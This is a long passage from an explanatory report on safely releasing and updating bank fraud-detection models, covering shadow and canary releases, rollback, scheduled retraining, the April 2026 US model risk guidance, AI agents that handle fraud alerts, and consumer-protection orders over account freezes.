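The two models flag almost the same number of payments, 53,475 and 54,000, but they disagree on 25,475, which a report comparing only the totals would miss. Specialists can't review that many, but they can group them by shop type, country and age of card, and sample the largest groups. Suppose that 6,000 of the 13,000 new flags are for parking. Some car-park machines send no country code, and the new model treats a blank country as a foreign one. Nobody had noticed this in the stored data, because a nightly job fills in the blanks. The developers can fix the fault before it affects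 any drivers.

How much a bank learns about the quality of the scores depends on how easily people can check them. In *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), Neal Lathia, who led machine learning at Monzo at the time, describes a system meant to send automatic replies to customers' messages. His team ran it in shadow, had staff judge a sample of its decisions, and knew its precision and recall within days. Staff could judge a reply by reading the customer's message, but they can't tell from a payment record whether the cardholder made the purchase. To measure precision and recall for a fraud model, a bank therefore has to wait for disputes, and it may never get labels for the payments that the current model blocks.

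Shadow running can't show how people would react to the new model's decisions. If the new model would have blocked a criminal's payment but the current model lets it through, the criminal has no reason to change tactics. If the payment were blocked, the criminal might try a smaller amount at another shop a minute later. The bank can count the text messages it would have sent to honest customers, but not how many of those customers would have ignored them, rung the call centre or paid with another bank's card.

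The homelessness-prevention trial in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) had the same limit. Researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless and left the existing system for awarding rental assistance unchanged. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, which confirmed the precision the researchers had expected. The trial could not show whether rental assistance would have kept those people housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to test that.

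### Experiments on what shadow running catches

The only experiment here that compares shadow running with earlier tests on planted faults comes from robotics. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, upgraded the software of a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Some upgrades were harmless and others were deliberately faulty, such as versions that required wider permissions or kept retrying after a failure. Among the faults that the team detected by running the new versions, 60% appeared in tests in an isolated copy of the system and 40% appeared only in shadow running.

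The team also compared a full set of staged checks with installing each upgrade unchecked. Without checks, the rate of unsafe upgrades going into use reached 60% by the last of six rounds, while with checks it stayed at zero. Robots with checked upgrades completed slightly fewer tasks, 67.4% against 72.9%, though that gap could be due to chance. A bank shouldn't expect the same 40%, because the figure depends on which faults the team planted, and even the "live" stage was a simulation.

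*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a single case from real use, a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. The program raised no false alarms on four clean examples in offline tests, but on its first live run, in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. This false alarm would have recurred every day if the program had been in force. The developers fixed it the same day, and the program then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm.

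The test used only four examples, and a larger one might have exposed the fault earlier. The 26 quiet days are also weak evidence that the program works, because it would have been just as quiet if it had stopped detecting anything. A bank that runs a fraud model in shadow should also feed it some known frauds to check that it still detects them.

### Canary release

After shadow running, the new model makes real decisions for a small share of customers. A random 1% of all customers is the most informative sample. Starting with small payments or long-standing customers would do less harm, but it would leave the hardest cases untested until full release.

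The bank should assign whole customers, rather than individual payments, to the test slice. If it sent a random 1% of payments to the new model, a customer whose supermarket payment the model blocked could try again, and the second attempt would almost certainly go to the old model and succeed. The customer would be confused, and the bank would hardly notice the new model's mistake. A criminal could also get past a stricter model by retrying. Earlier decisions also affect later payments. If the new model freezes an account on Monday, the old model never receives the payments the customer would have made on Tuesday, so the bank can no longer tell which model caused which outcome.

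A simple way to assign customers is to combine each customer number with a label for the release and run the result through a hash function, which always gives the same random-looking number for the same input. Customers whose hash falls in the lowest 1% of the range get the new model. Raising the share to 5% adds customers without removing any, and using a new label for the next release selects different customers. The two groups aren't completely separate, because a criminal with hundreds of stolen cards will probably hold some from each and may notice which are easier to use.

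The bank also needs a control group, for example another random 1% of customers who stay on the old model. Comparing customers on the new model with the previous week's figures is not enough, because a payday, a holiday or a new scam could change the results. Ideally the control group runs on a freshly started copy of the old model, because newly started software is often slow for a while and the bank might otherwise blame the new model for the delay.

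Before releasing a model, the bank writes down what would make it halt the rollout. The podcast interview *Continuous Deployment of Critical ML Applications* (Ameisen, Brinkmann and Sroka, 2022) discusses how Stripe does this. Ameisen worked there on the model that allows or blocks each charge. The team had turned the company's expectations into code, including a cap on how far a new model may change the share of charges it acts on in a given country. Ameisen worried about a model that is good on average but blocks every payment to podcast producers, a group so small that nobody would notice. Limits for separate groups of customers guard against that. Counting people as well as payments also helps, because 500 flags might fall on 500 customers or on 50. Nubank advises teams to track how many people's accounts the fraud model blocks each day.

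### A schedule for the example bank

The following schedule is illustrative. In every canary stage the control group is the same size as the slice.

| Stage | Who is affected | Minimum time | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shadow run | Nobody (1% of payments) | 2 days | Live inputs match the training calculation for 99.9% of payments | The live system slows down |
| Full shadow run | Nobody (all payments) | 14 days | Total flags are within 10% of the old model's, and specialists can explain the largest groups of disagreements | More than 0.1% of scores are late |
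| 1% canary | 1% of customers | 7 days | Daily flags are within 20% of the control group's | In any hour, flags are three times the control group's and number at least 30, or more than 0.1% of scores are late |
| 5% canary | 5% of customers | 14 days | Daily flags are within 10%, and complaints are no more than 10% higher | Hourly flags, or confirmed fraud losses so far, are double the control group's |
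| 25% canary | 25% of customers | 14 days | Daily flags are within 5%, and complaints are no higher | Hourly flags are 50% higher, or confirmed losses are 25% higher |
| Full release | 95% of customers, with 5% kept on the old model | 30 days | No limit is broken | As in the 25% canary |

The limits get tighter because larger groups give steadier numbers. A 1% slice produces about 535 flags a day. Two groups of that size would typically differ by around 30 flags by chance alone, so a limit of 20%, or 107 flags, leaves room for ordinary variation. The slice produces only about 22 flags an hour, and far fewer at night, so the hourly rule requires a large multiple and a minimum count. A model meant to flag many more payments than the old one needs different limits, and the bank should set them beforehand.

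Suppose a fault makes the new model's false positive rate five times as high. If every customer were on the new model, the fault would cause about 8,300 extra wrong flags an hour. In the 1% canary it would cause about 83, bringing the canary group to about 105 flags in an average hour, compared with 22 in the control group. The hourly rule would almost certainly stop the release by the end of the first busy hour.

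Fraud losses show up much later than flags. The stages before full release take 51 days. If fraud reports arrived as slowly as Ant International's, about two-thirds of those from the 1% canary would have come in by the end of that period. The canary would also contain only about 50 frauds a day, too few to reveal a modest fall in recall, though it can still catch a broken model quickly.

### Rolling back

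The bank should let software stop a release but have a person approve each widening, because an unnecessary rollback delays the release by a few days, while widening a bad release harms more customers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that automates both steps for AI that processes business documents. The new version gets, for instance, 10% of live traffic, and the system rolls it back if its results get worse or gives it all the traffic if they hold up. In payments, going from 10% to all traffic in one step would expose the other 90% of customers at once to any problem that appears only at scale, such as too many alerts for the specialists to handle.

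A rollback works only if the old model is still running, with up-to-date inputs and its own thresholds. If the bank has stopped updating an input that only the old model uses, that model will come back with stale data. In the robot experiment, Qin and colleagues also changed the operating conditions after an upgrade, for example by corrupting the arm's observations, and then tried to roll back, which succeeded in 79.8% of cases. A bank should therefore rehearse its rollback, ideally during the 1% canary.

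Switching models does not reverse earlier decisions. Accounts that the new model froze stay frozen until someone releases them, and the shopper whose card failed has already left the shop. The bank can use its log of which model version handled each payment to find these customers and correct any mistakes.

Monzo can also set a rate limit at any stage on each type of action, such as opening a fraud investigation. Once the system reaches the limit, it stops applying that action and alerts an engineer. This contains a faulty model within minutes, even after full release. But a real wave of fraud can also reach the limit, and the bank would then stop protecting people when they most needed it, unless the engineer raised the limit quickly.

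### Trials between rival models and instant switches

People often use "canary release" and "champion-challenger trial" interchangeably because both split live traffic between two models. Lathia complains about teams that call a staged roll-out an experiment. A canary release introduces a model that the bank already intends to use, and it ends when everyone has the model or the bank has withdrawn it. A champion-challenger trial tests which model is better. It usually needs larger groups and more time, and the bank may well keep the current model, the champion.

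DoorDash uses such a trial as its final stage and gives the new model all the traffic only after a statistically significant improvement. Adyen runs several models at once on different shares of its traffic and promotes one when it is confident that the model beats the current one. In a client's system that Thoughtworks describes, challengers run in shadow, without affecting customers, until the client promotes one. Lathia is wary of live splits in fraud monitoring, where decisions are few and each matters a great deal, and would not send customers down an untested path. That is a good argument for running a model in shadow first, but a weaker one against a live trial afterwards, since a model's behaviour is still partly unknown until it makes real decisions.

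An instant switch, which engineers call a blue-green deployment, uses two complete systems. One handles every payment while the bank updates the other, and then the bank moves all traffic to the updated one at once. The bank can move the traffic back just as fast, which makes this a good way to replace servers or databases. But any fault in the updated system reaches every customer at the same time. A fault that took an hour to notice would affect about 417,000 payments at the example bank, compared with about 4,200 in a 1% canary.

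### Thresholds, rules and reference data

Retraining a model can drastically change a bank's decisions even if the model's code stays the same. Almeida, writing about automatic retraining at Nubank, warns that teams may need to adjust their thresholds every time they retrain a model. The same score may mean something different under the new model. If 0.5% of payments score above 80 under the old model and 0.8% under the new one, leaving the threshold at 80 adds 30,000 flags a day at the example bank, even if the new model ranks payments better. Almeida recommends calibrated scores, which are true probabilities. About 80 in 100 payments with a calibrated score of 80% are fraudulent, whichever model produced the score.

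Stripe sets separate thresholds for hundreds of large users, so one release can involve hundreds of small decisions. Ameisen advises having software suggest each threshold and a person confirm it. If the person has changed nothing after a few rounds, the team can automate the confirmation.

Rules need staged testing too. A rule that blocks payments above £500 to new payees takes a minute to write and affects customers immediately, without any training on data and often without validation. ezrules therefore lets users run a new version of a rule in shadow. Nubank's shadow stage covers rules as well as models.

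Reference data, such as merchant tables, lists of suspicious devices and country risk ratings, is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose a supplier sends the bank a new merchant table that codes a supermarket chain as gambling. The model, rules and thresholds haven't changed, so nothing starts the release process, but the next morning thousands of people can't pay for their groceries. The bank could score payments with both the old and new tables for a day, then use the new one for 1% of customers first, as it would with a new model.

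Some changes can't wait for a staged release. When criminals are using a known list of stolen cards, the bank needs to block those cards within minutes. A rate limit is more useful here than a slow release, because it lets the list take effect immediately but caps the damage if someone uploaded the wrong file.

### Customers who never agreed to take part

The customers in a canary slice are treated differently from everyone else without being asked, and they bear all the harm if the new model is faulty. Two people could make the same purchase on the same day, and the bank could freeze only one of their accounts because it had randomly assigned them to different models.

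Supporters of staged release answer that every new model changes how a bank treats people without their consent, and a full release does so to everyone at once. If the new model has a fault, a canary release exposes 1% of customers instead of 100%, and the bank finds the fault sooner. This argument is persuasive if the bank has already tested the model and knows of no way in which it is worse. It would not justify trying a model that had already done badly in shadow running.

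The answer also leaves out how severe the treatment is, and a frozen account does far more harm than an extra text message. In the first stage, the bank could therefore text the customer about any payment that only the new model would block, instead of blocking it. The trial would then reveal less about the effects of blocking. Leaving vulnerable customers out of the trial also limits what the bank learns, because it wouldn't see how the model treats them until full release. It may be better to include them and have staff check their cases within the hour.

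If the bank told each customer in the test group, criminals would also learn which cards the new model covers. The bank can instead explain publicly that it tests changes on small groups, choose different people each time, and give anyone with a blocked payment a quick way to reach a person.

Random treatment can also be applied to payments that would normally be blocked. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* how Stripe lets a small random share of these through, within a budget, to learn how many are fraudulent. Cardholders and merchants have to deal with the resulting fraud, so a bank that copies the practice should at least cover their losses.

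Customers in the control group can lose out too. If the new model's recall is ten percentage points higher than the old one's, the 5% of customers whom the example bank keeps on the old model suffer about 25 more undetected frauds a day than they would on the new one. The bank should therefore move them to the new model as soon as the test shows that it is better.

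## The view that slow updates are the greater danger

The example bank's staged release takes 51 days to reach every customer, and it starts only after validators have approved the model. Criminals keep changing their methods throughout. Some banks and trade associations therefore see delay as the larger risk. They think heavy rules for models can cost more in undetected fraud than they save by catching faults.

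### What a 90-day wait costs

Suppose the example bank's recall falls evenly from 70% to 60% while a replacement model waits 90 days for approval. On average, recall is five points lower than at the start. The bank receives 5,000 fraudulent payments a day, so over the whole wait it misses

5,000 × 0.05 × 90 = 22,500

more frauds than it would have at 70%. If the average loss is €200, that costs about €4.5 million. With an average loss of €150, which is closer to the UK figure for remote card fraud, the cost would be about €3.4 million.

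When recall falls steadily, the cost of waiting grows with the square of the wait, because a longer wait means more days of losses and a worse model by the end. If a 90-day wait costs €4.5 million, a 45-day wait costs about €1.1 million and a 30-day wait €0.5 million. Halving the 90-day wait therefore saves about three times as much as eliminating the remaining 45 days. The €4.5 million would also pay for 30 more validators at €150,000 a year each, so a bank with these losses has a stronger case for quicker validation than for less of it.

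The calculation assumes that recall would have stayed at 70% without the queue. One prompt release wouldn't keep it there, because the new model would also age and the bank would have to keep replacing it. But fraud can also change suddenly. If a new attack cut recall to 60% on the first day, waiting 90 days would cost €9 million.

A rushed release saves money only if the new model works. The table shows how long different faults would have to last before they cost €4.5 million. The calculation uses €200 for each missed fraud and an assumed €5 for each wrong flag, to cover messages, staff time and lost business.

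| Fault after a full release | Extra errors per day | Cost per day | Time to reach €4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is 10 points lower | 500 missed frauds | €100,000 | 45 days |
| The model catches no fraud | 3,500 missed frauds | €700,000 | 6 days |
| The false positive rate doubles | 50,000 wrong flags | €250,000 | 18 days |
| The false positive rate is five times as high | 200,000 wrong flags | €1 million | 4.5 days |
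| The model flags every payment | 9.9 million wrong flags | €50 million | 2 hours |

Most of these faults would have to go unnoticed for days to cost as much as the delay. They also occur in only some releases, whereas every release waits in the queue. If a full review stops a serious fault in one release out of ten, that fault would have to cost €45 million to justify the wait. A bank that skips the queue can still keep the canary stage, in which a false positive rate five times too high would cost only about €10,000 a day.

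This argument is weakest for faults that raise no immediate alarm. Fraud reports arrive so late that a ten-point drop in recall could well go unnoticed for 45 days. The €5 is also an average over many customers who answer a text message and a few who lose access to their whole account, so it is a poor measure of what happens to those few.

### What the banks' trade associations asked for

In June 2025, the three US banking agencies asked the public how to reduce payments fraud. The request covered cheques, transfers through the automated clearing house (the US system for batches of bank payments), wires and instant payments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Seek Information on Actions to Address Payments Fraud*, which does not list card payments.

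The Bank Policy Institute (2025), which represents large US banks and foreign banks operating in the country, replied that banks must be able to adapt to new kinds of fraud without "outdated regulatory requirements or rigid compliance models". It wanted supervisors to judge banks by results, not by whether they had followed a process. It also cited FBI figures showing that Americans reported losses of more than $16 billion in 2024, more than double the figure three years earlier.

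The institute used "compliance models" to mean ways of complying with rules, not fraud models. It mainly asked for other things, such as legal permission to hold suspicious electronic payments, protection for banks that share fraud data, and duties on telephone and social media companies to stop scams. The Clearing House (2025), another bank association, also wanted more data sharing and duties on other industries. It cited official figures showing that fraud in payments other than cards rose 271% between 2020 and 2024. BAFT, a trade association for international banking, asked for protection for banks that pause suspicious payments. These replies are good evidence that banks feel hampered in fighting fraud, but only weak evidence that model validation is the cause.

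The complaint about model rules is much plainer in a letter the Bank Policy Institute sent to the White House science office later that year. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, the institute warned that outdated supervision was delaying AI tools essential for fraud detection, and called for modernising "legacy model risk frameworks". PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) gives a similar account.

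The institute's members would save money under lighter rules, which is a reason to be cautious about the complaint but not to dismiss it. Rising fraud does not show that slow approvals let it through. A bank could show that only by publishing how long its new models waited for approval and how much fraud the old ones missed in the meantime. Such public figures are hard to find, so the 90-day queue in the example is an assumption.

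### The guidance of 17 April 2026

Six months after that letter, the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the replacement as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

A bank below the $30 billion mark may still need to follow the guidance if it has many complex models or unusual activities. The OCC tells community banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance applies to them subject to these limits. It had already told them in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

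For banks within its scope, the amount of checking depends on a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can measure by portfolio size. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to record it and watch for changes that would make it material. The example bank's fraud model is clearly material. A small model that sorts alerts by urgency might not be if specialists reach all the alerts the same day, and the bank could then update it with little formality.

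The definition of a model has narrowed to "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no such theory behind their design or use. Investigators who spot a new attack can therefore write a fixed rule against it without the guidance applying. That helps them respond the same day, but a fixed rule can do as much damage as a model, as Bank of America's filter did when it froze people's unemployment benefits. The boundary is also unclear, because a rule with a £500 limit arguably does have a theory behind it if an analyst chose the limit by fitting a statistical model to past fraud.

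Banks no longer have to review every model at least once a year. The timing and depth of validation now depend on several factors, including how often and how much a model changes. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. A bank could take this as permission to put validators alongside the developers, which would shorten the wait for validation. It would still have to show that the validators are independent enough to object.

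A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but may use it earlier in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need. It should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Suppose criminals find a way to exploit refunds, and the example bank trains a new model to detect it in three days. The bank could use the model at once on refund payments only, and let it send texts but not block anything. Specialists could check a sample of its flags every day, and the bank could switch it off after 30 days unless the validators have approved it.

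The agencies did not define "urgent", and because fraud is always changing, a bank could call almost any release urgent. Its auditors could detect this by counting how many of the year's releases used the exception and how many of those the validators later finished reviewing.

Under the most disputed sentence in SR 26-2, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote to that sentence preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner therefore cannot criticise the example bank merely because it has no validation report for its fraud model, but the agencies could still act if the bank released a broken model without any checks and wrongly froze thousands of accounts.

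The OCC's bulletin and its press release (OCC, 2026) repeat the sentence without the footnote, so a manager who read only those could easily think the agencies had given up more than they had. The summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is more careful, saying that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

Supporters of faster updates welcomed the change. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion column in American Banker, says that the 2011 guidance was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. That reading is generous, because the agencies wrote that models are essential to banks' competitiveness but did not tell banks to weigh the harm a delay could cause. The columnist also argues that validating fraud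 models before launch is nearly impossible because their behaviour keeps changing in use. This doesn't apply to the banks in the ECB's workshops, whose models stay fixed between releases and so can be validated as thoroughly as the banks like.

### Retraining on a schedule

A bank can shorten the wait and keep the review by validating its retraining process instead of every retrained version. Validators examine the data sources, inputs, training method and tests once, then agree with the developers how far a new version may differ from the one before. Software retrains the model on a schedule, such as monthly, and a version that stays within the agreed ranges goes straight to shadow running. Any version outside those ranges goes to the validators.

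SR 26-2 does not set out such a scheme, but it leaves room for one by tying validation to the frequency and scope of changes. For the example bank, the ranges might look like this:

| What changes | Release after automatic checks | Return to the validators |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same sources, one month newer | A new source, or payments from a new country |
| Inputs | Same list | Any input added or removed |
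| Method | Same type of model, with settings inside the tested limits | A different type of model |
| Recall on the newest labelled payments | At most 1 point below the current model's, at the same false positive rate | Lower than that |
| Number of flags | Within 10% of the current model's | Any larger change |
| Use | Same payments, same actions | A new payment type, or blocking where the bank used to send a text |

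If recall falls as fast as in the earlier example and each new version restores it to 70%, monthly retraining would cut the loss over 90 days from €4.5 million to €1.5 million, and weekly retraining would cut it to €350,000.

In practice, weekly retraining would gain less than that, because a new version can learn to detect a new kind of fraud only from labelled payments. The newest attacks, which the bank most hopes to catch by retraining often, have the fewest labels.

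Small changes can also add up. If every monthly version flags 10% more payments than the one before, each stays within its range, but after 12 months the bank flags about three times as many payments as at the start. The software should therefore compare each version with both the previous one and the last one that validators fully reviewed.

With automatic retraining, a data fault can also keep affecting the model after engineers have repaired the source. If a broken feed reports the 24-hour payment count as zero for two weeks, the next version learns from that data that a stolen card in heavy use can have a count of zero, and it gives the count less weight. Checking the training data for such faults before each run matters more when nobody reviews the result by hand.

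Monthly versions don't fit the example bank's 51-day release schedule either, because the next version would be ready before the last one reached every customer. A routine refresh needs a shorter schedule, perhaps three days in shadow mode and a week with 5% of customers, but the bank would then mostly learn about a fall in recall after full release.

### Frozen and refreshed models compared

The direct comparison of the two policies comes from lending, not fraud. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, replayed past loans to test how well each policy predicted which borrowers would fall behind on their payments. One policy kept the best initial model unchanged. The other trained rival models every month or quarter and replaced the model in use whenever a rival did better on recent loans whose outcomes were known.

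The table shows the results in the twelfth round, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Loans | Length of a round | Frozen model | Refreshed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans from a US online lender | Month | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small-business loans | Quarter | 0.889 | 0.948 |
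| Two-wheeler loans in India | Month | 0.599 | 0.725 |

The last row is unreliable. The two scores differ by 12.6 points, but the paper gives the gain as 3.1 points, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. In the other two rows, refreshing the model helped. For personal loans, the 30% of borrowers ranked riskiest included 55.4% of the defaulters with the refreshed model and 53.2% with the frozen one. For small-business loans, the shares were 96.6% with the refreshed model and 87.4% with the frozen one, which was three years old by the end.

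The system refreshed its models in two ways, either adding new loans to all the old ones or dropping the oldest loans as new ones arrived. Each method produced the best model in some rounds. For fraud, dropping old data adds the risk that the model will miss an old trick when criminals use it again.

Fraud models probably gain more from refreshing than credit models do, because borrowers do not study a lender's model to beat it. Lenders also wait longer for their labels, while most fraud labels arrive within three months. For the personal loans, the outcome was whether a borrower fell 90 days behind within a year, so even a newly trained model had learned from old loans.

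But a replay of past data can show only the benefits of refreshing, because it leaves out broken feeds, engineers installing the wrong version, and customers losing access to their accounts after a bad update. Amed and colleagues also tested every rival model on recent loans before using it, and they kept people involved in the choice. Their results therefore support frequent updates only when each update has to pass a test.

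### AI agents that handle fraud alerts

The April 2026 guidance does not cover agentic AI or generative AI, which produces text and other content. In a footnote, the agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance still covers typical fraud scores, but not AI agents that handle the alerts those scores produce. Such an agent might read the account's history, message the customer, interpret the reply, and then close the alert or freeze the account.

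Suppose the example bank gives all 53,475 daily alerts to an agent. The supplier updates the language model behind it, and the agent starts closing one in five alerts about real fraud as harmless. That lets through 700 more frauds a day, as many as if recall had fallen by 14 points, and costs €140,000 a day. Reports on the fraud score would still show a recall of 70%, because the validated score flagged those payments correctly. The losses come from the agent, which the guidance doesn't cover.

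In American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion column, a critic agrees that the old rules did not suit language models but objects that the agencies removed them without replacing them. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When several agents work together, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and an error can pass through all of them without anyone being responsible for the whole chain. The critic still expects examiners to ask banks how they test and monitor their agents, and thinks banks should be able to name the person accountable for each agent.

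The agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in May that the agencies still planned to issue it. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that they had done so.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US administration's new name for AI, announced a framework for examiners on 4 November. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and lists fraud detection among the uses it covers. The OCC advises examiners to consider what could happen if an agent failed, rather than how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that measure, an agent that can freeze accounts needs much stricter controls than one that summarises alerts for a specialist.

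The framework fills only part of the gap. It sets no requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deployment and after each material change, a bank may write down what an agent is allowed to do, and it may review a system more or less often depending on how fast the system changes. The framework is for the OCC's own examiners, but state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

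Examiners may therefore be asking more than the written rules suggest. In *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, Tolomia (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

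Others want firmer rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes state attorneys general asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The same objection applies to ordinary fraud models. If examiners can act only once a practice is unsafe, they may not discover a badly checked model until it has harmed customers.

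A bank can check its agent without waiting for any of these rules. Each day, specialists could pick 200 of the alerts the agent closed and phone the customers. If the agent were closing one in five real frauds, about three of the 200 would be fraud, so the fault would probably show up on the first day. At five minutes a call, the check would take about 17 hours of staff time a day.

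## The view that the customer's treatment matters more than the model

A daily check on closed alerts protects customers whom criminals are robbing, but consumer-protection authorities have paid more attention to customers whom banks flag by mistake. Every fraud model makes such mistakes. The example bank flags about 50,000 genuine payments a day, and a much better model would still flag thousands. The authorities argue that the harm depends on what the bank does after a flag and how quickly it corrects a mistake.

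The main evidence comes from two consent orders that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer-finance law, issued in 2022 against Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The banks accepted the terms without a trial and neither admitted nor denied the findings, which no court tested.

### Bank of America's benefit cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states, including California, to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. The states decided who was eligible and sent the money, and the bank ran the accounts. Cardholders could report payments they hadn't made and ask for a refund. Until late September 2020, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, staff handling these claims could compare the place of the transaction with where the cardholder lived, look at cash machine footage or contact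 the cardholder.

Claims surged that summer. On 28 September 2020, the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter with three indicators, which the order does not name. If a claim met any of them, the bank concluded that no error had occurred, refused the refund and froze the account. A frozen account could not pay out benefits or receive new ones. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose both the stolen money and access to any money left in the account.

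The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

Until 8 June 2021, the bank decided claims from more than 100,000 cardholders on the filter's result alone. About 188,000 claims came from people whom the bank had wrongly turned down. The order does not give the number of claims that the filter rightly refused, so outsiders can't work out its precision. That number may have been large, since the CFPB acknowledged in its press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, that many criminals had obtained benefits and then filed false claims to get more.

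In late September or early October 2020, the bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 claims from Californians that it had already investigated and paid, and took the refunds back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

From 4 October to 2 December 2020, a fault kept the bank from freezing the accounts that the filter flagged, which was the filter's main sanction. After discovering the fault, the bank froze those accounts around 17 December, except where an appeal was pending or had succeeded. Because many flagged accounts had stayed open for weeks, the bank could have measured how much money criminals took from them, and therefore how much fraud the freezes prevented. The order does not mention any such comparison.

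Customers had great trouble getting their accounts back. The letters refusing their claims did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent Californians a separate letter several days after the freeze, but some never got one. Customers generally had to prove their identity to California's Employment Development Department, not the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. Bank staff met the department dozens of times that summer without telling it about the filter. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

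Customers went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their car.

On 18 March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A blocked card could not make payments, but the cardholder could unblock it by proving their identity directly to the bank. The same filter still refused claims, but the bank's mistakes became easier to undo. The order does not compare waiting times before and after that date, though doing so would be a good test of how much the response matters.

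The bank paid a $100 million penalty to the CFPB, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. It also had to repay the claims it had wrongly refused, add a lump sum for the harm done while accounts were frozen, and let customers claim more if they could prove larger losses to an independent administrator. The CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, puts the harm to customers at hundreds of millions of dollars.

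A filter of three fixed indicators would probably fall outside the 2026 US definition of a model, assuming the bank did not fit the indicators to past fraud. This is an inference, because no supervisor has publicly applied the definition to this filter. If it is correct, the model risk guidance would not apply to a bank building the same filter today, but consumer law still would.

### Two weeks without money at Wells Fargo

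Wells Fargo customers were harmed even though employees reviewed the flags. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank describes an automated system that flagged accounts with suspicious deposits and passed them to employees. From at least 2011 to October 2016, when the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts.

Suppose a customer with $900 of wages in the bank pays in a $5,000 cheque that turns out to be forged. The bank could lose money if the customer withdraws the $5,000 before the cheque bounces. Holding that sum would deal with the risk, but Wells Fargo's usual practice would have frozen the $900 as well. In its summary, *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A*, the CFPB faults the bank for freezing accounts "when lesser restraints were available".

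The freezes affected more than one million customers. On average they went at least two weeks without their money, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. Wells Fargo agreed to provide over $160 million in remediation, or about $160 each, with a minimum of $150. Some of these customers were probably not innocent, but the order doesn't state how many of the suspected deposits were fraudulent. The order's $1.7 billion penalty also covers car loans, mortgages and fees, so it doesn't show how seriously the agency took the freezes.

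### Which orders still stand

On 28 January 2025, almost eleven months before the order's three-year limit, Wells Fargo (2025) announced that the order against it had ended.

Bank of America was under two orders, one from the OCC and one from the CFPB. The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early, and it appears to be still in force. The agency's case page showed no termination in late June 2026, and *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, 2026), a list dated 13 July, does not include the order.

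That list does include a similar order against U.S. Bank, which had also frozen benefit cards in 2020 without giving people an adequate way to prove who they were. The CFPB ended that order in September 2025.

### Holding a payment before freezing an account

Those who put the customer's treatment first want the bank to use the mildest restraint that will stop the fraud. The example bank might use these five restraints, listed from mildest to harshest.

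| Restraint | What the customer can still do | When it fits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask by text message | Make the payment after replying "yes" | An unusual purchase on a familiar card | The customer replies |
| Hold one payment or deposit | Use the rest of the money | A doubtful payee or cheque | It lapses after a day unless a specialist renews it |
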